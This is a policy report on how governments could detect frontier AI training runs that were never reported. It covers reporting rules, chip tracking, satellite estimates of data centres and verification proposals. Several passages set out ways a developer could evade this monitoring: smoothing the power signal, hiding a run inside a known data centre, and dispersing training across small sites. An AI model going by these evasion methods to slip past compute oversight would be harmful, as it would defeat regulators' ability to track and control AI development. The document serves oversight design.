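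The main drawback of a company-level trigger for advance notice is that it gives no date for any run. An official would know that a company spends $1 billion a year on AI, but not whether its next run starts tomorrow or in ten months. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on new capabilities, and extra disclosure when a company makes a major decision, such as adopting a new form of training. But a company might not consider a very large run that used familiar methods a major decision, and the proposal sets no deadline for disclosing major decisions before training begins.

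A law could require companies that spend above a threshold to list every planned run over a fairly low level, such as 10^25 operations, with its dates and expected compute. Both halves of the 1.2 × 10^26 project would then appear on the list. The law would still need a cumulative compute trigger to cover companies below the spending threshold.

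## Could a government find a run that was not reported?

A government that receives no notice can't tell whether a developer has no run to report or is hiding one. To find out, it needs information from somebody other than the developer, such as cluster owners, chipmakers, cloud companies or employees. Most of these sources can show that a large cluster exists and is busy, but few can show whether the cluster is training a new model, serving users or running experiments.

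### Reports from cluster owners

The rule BIS proposed in 2024 would have made companies report large clusters as well as training runs, so officials could have compared the two lists. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40 per cent of its top speed, performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, enough for 12 runs of 10^26 operations each. Officials would have had reason to question an owner that reported such a cluster but no runs.

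The rule proposed in the Federal Register did not require owners to account for how they used their machines, although BIS could have asked. An owner could have answered that its cluster was serving customers, which is often true. A yearly statement showing how much of each cluster's computing went to training, experiments and customers would have given officials something to audit.

These reports are an independent check only if the owner and the developer are different companies. According to Epoch AI, Oracle owns the Abilene site where OpenAI trains models, so a government could compare the two companies' reports. But xAI, which Epoch now lists as SpaceXAI, owns Colossus 2 itself. If it wanted to hide a run there, it could leave the run out of both reports.

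### Chip sales and locations

A chipmaker's sales records show who is buying a cluster before anyone switches it on. A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,000 H100s, so officials would have reason to ask about anyone who buys that many.

Resale and smuggling make these records less reliable. The news report *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* cites Senator Mike Rounds's office as saying that reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 H100s, which could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 88 days.

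Congress may soon require better records for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The act had not become law by early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

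Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) describes three ways to check a chip's location: inspections, sworn statements, and a signal the chip sends when it connects. The signal is the hardest to evade. In March 2026, the chip industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, though it has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology.

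A location signal would show that chips sold to a company in Malaysia are still there, but not what they are computing. The bill deals with chips that leave the United States, so it would add little to what officials know about clusters in Texas. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence to operate before connecting.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

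When a developer rents computing power, the cloud company knows who is paying and how many chips they use. The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text.

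The cloud company would have had 15 days to report after a covered transaction, such as signing an agreement to train a large model, or after learning of one. The report had to include:

- the customer's name, address, means of payment and ultimate owner
- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and finish dates
- the type of chip and the security of the model's weights

This is more than the EU requires from developers themselves. The report could also arrive before the run starts. If a customer signed on 1 March for a run starting on 1 June, the report would be due by 16 March. If the customer changed its plans during training and the model grew large enough to be covered, the cloud company would have to report that too.

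The rule's main weakness was that it exempted American customers. A foreign developer might have used an American shell company, though cloud companies would have had to check whether any foreigner owned 25 per cent or more of a customer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called customer checks costly and ineffective at reducing abuse on a large scale. That objection is stronger for hackers renting a few servers than for a customer spending $140 million on one run, because the cloud company would want to know who such a customer was anyway.

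The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump revoked the order on which its training reports were based. In November 2026, BIS issued a different rule, which took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues New Export Controls Targeting Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a lot of computing to companies from China or certain other countries.

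The new threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of top speed, they would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so any customer renting enough chips for a frontier run would be far above the threshold.

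Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across linked sites, so splitting the chips between two connected buildings does not avoid it. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. These checks will identify many large customers abroad, but they are not a register of training runs and do not cover an American developer training for itself.

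The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it the power to control it. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

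### Finding the buildings

Outsiders can learn a lot about AI data centres without any legal powers. Epoch AI tracks 96 of them using company announcements, building and air quality permits, and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help it tell a data centre from a warehouse.

Cooling equipment also indicates a cluster's size, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers count the cooling units and estimate each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

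The next step is to estimate the number of chips. Epoch usually counts 1,740 watts for a chip that draws 1,000, to cover the rest of the server and other computing equipment. A site with 100 megawatts for computing equipment could therefore hold about 57,000 such chips.

The method can go badly wrong if researchers misidentify the equipment. They once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they mistook one kind of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch thinks about 80 per cent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

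Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Abilene has about 1.0 million, New Carlisle 818,000, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta 769,000 and a Google site at Pryor, Oklahoma, 637,000.

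The table shows what a 90-day run would need at 40 per cent of top speed, assuming that one site does all the work.

| Size of run | H100s or equivalent | Tracked sites large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 32,000 | Many, and some sites too small to track |
| 10^27 operations | 320,000 | At least five |
| 3 × 10^27 operations | 965,000 | Two |

Very few places can host the largest runs, though the estimates could easily be off by a site or two. A run at the American threshold is much harder to spot. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, it needs only about 27 megawatts, while Epoch generally tracks sites planned for at least 100 megawatts. Epoch also estimates that its database covers only 45 per cent of the world's AI computing (range 30 to 78 per cent).

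### Telling training from other work

Finding a cluster does not show what it is being used for. One site can run many jobs for several customers, and the contracts are often secret. The user may also be a different company from the owner. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceXAI owns.

Electricity use can help reveal a training run. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results at the same time, so their power use rises and falls together. Serving customers produces a less regular pattern that follows demand. But in 2025, engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia published ways to smooth out the swings from training, because these can strain the grid. A company could use these methods only to protect the grid and still make its training harder to recognise.

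Reinforcement learning is harder still to identify from outside, because generating attempts at a task looks a lot like generating answers for customers.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the computation itself. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an earlier language model, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with four parts:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if the weights change.
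2. The developer keeps a record of its training, including the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints.
3. Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to account for the fingerprints. They repeat short stretches of the training to see whether one checkpoint really leads to the next.
4. Governments track who owns the chips, so that a company cannot use undeclared ones.

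Random checks make it practical to look for an unreported run, because inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them throughout a hidden run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, they have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one that was used in the run.

Repeating the training exactly is hard because different chips round numbers differently and the errors build up. In 2023, Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud used small language models to test ways of detecting false training records. The next year, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh reproduced training exactly across different types of Nvidia chip. Their language model had 117 million parameters, and the largest Llama 3 model has about 3,500 times as many.

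*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, proposed combining several checks so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all of them. Some would use security features inside the chips or separate devices that monitor the cluster, and others would rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper acknowledged that researchers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies.

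| Method | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| A chip reports its location | Nvidia has the technology and plans to require some foreign cloud companies to use it |
| A chip proves which firmware it is running | Available on Nvidia's H100 and later chips |
| An inspector repeats part of a training run | Shown with small models |
| Every chip keeps a log of weights that its owner cannot alter | A design |
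| Separate devices confirm what a whole cluster is computing | Mostly a design |

The methods closest to being ready for use reveal little about training. The more revealing ones would give inspectors access to weights and training data, which developers guard closely, so inspectors might have to work inside a secure facility that both sides trust.

### Employees who report a run

A government could learn of an unreported run from an engineer on the project, who knows what the cluster is being used for. If 100 people know about a hidden run and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will. The real figure could be lower, because people who work for the same company, and often own its stock, may all keep quiet for the same reasons.

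Employees who disclose an unreported run have uneven legal protection. California's SB 53 protects employees who report violations of that law or serious dangers, but its main protections cover only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer responsible for pretraining might not qualify. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to give notice of a run, so failing to do so doesn't violate it. In Europe, where notice is compulsory, the AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports in November 2025.

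The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill on chip smuggling that the Senate has passed, is a useful model for encouraging people to report hidden training runs. It would give people who report export control violations 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines and forbid employers to retaliate. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days. The deadline for training runs would need to be much shorter, since many runs would be two-thirds finished by then.

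### Is a large run too conspicuous to hide?

The argument that detection is easy starts with the largest sites. A company cannot build a gigawatt data centre without permits, power lines, billions of dollars' worth of chips and thousands of workers. If Epoch AI can find these sites from public documents and images it buys, a government with subpoenas and access to utility records can certainly find them too.

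That argument works well against a secret cluster but badly against a secret run in a known one. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would use only about 3 per cent of Abilene's computing capacity, and an outside observer could not distinguish it from the site's ordinary work. A company that wanted to hide a run would therefore do better to use a known data centre than to build a secret one.

Developers can also spread training over several sites. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra across more than one data centre in 2023, but it relied on very fast connections. Google DeepMind then published DiLoCo, a method that needs about 500 times less communication because groups of chips train separately and exchange results only occasionally. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a 10-billion-parameter model on chips across three continents. The run used 1 trillion tokens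 of data and took about 6 × 10^22 operations, a 1,700th of the American threshold.

This shows that dispersed training is possible, but not that it is a cheap way to train a frontier model. If the method worked well at larger scales, a developer could do a run of 10^26 operations across ten sites of about three megawatts each, and satellites would be almost useless for finding them. The developer would still need 32,000 H100s or their equivalent. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the chips and buildings would cost about $1 billion. Sales records and cloud customer checks would be much more useful than satellite images if officials could link purchases made through different companies.

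### How likely must detection be to deter?

A company that cares only about money has a reason to report if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from hiding the run.

The gain from not reporting a run depends on what reporting would cost. Under a simple notice rule, a company may save little more than the cost of the paperwork, about $133,000 a year on the earlier figures. A 60-day notice period could cost far more. In the earlier example, a 49-day delay cost $1 billion.

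| What the company avoids | Gain | Penalty | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | $133,000 | $900,000, the FRONTIER Act's fine for 90 days without a current disclosure statement | 15% |
| A 49-day delay | $1 billion | The same $900,000 | No chance is high enough |
| A 49-day delay | $1 billion | About $10 billion, close to the EU's maximum fine for Alphabet | 10% |

The first two rows apply only if Congress adds planned runs to the disclosure statement. The third is optimistic, because regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. A company that expected to pay less than a tenth of the maximum would gain from hiding the run even if it were certain to be caught.

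Fines for cloud companies can grow with the size of the run. Under the 2024 proposal, a company that failed to report could have been fined up to twice the value of the transaction, or $280 million for a $140 million rental. If its profit was 30 per cent of the price, a 15 per cent chance of the full fine would have cancelled the expected gain. People who wilfully broke the rule could also have gone to prison for up to 20 years.

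Early detection adds to the penalty if officials can stop the run. A company caught halfway through a 90-day run on a one-gigawatt cluster, and forbidden to use the result, would already have wasted about $900 million of computing. If officials find out only after the company has put the model to use, most of the deterrence has to come from the fine. If the chance of being caught is one in five, the fine would have to be more than five times the company's gain to deter it.
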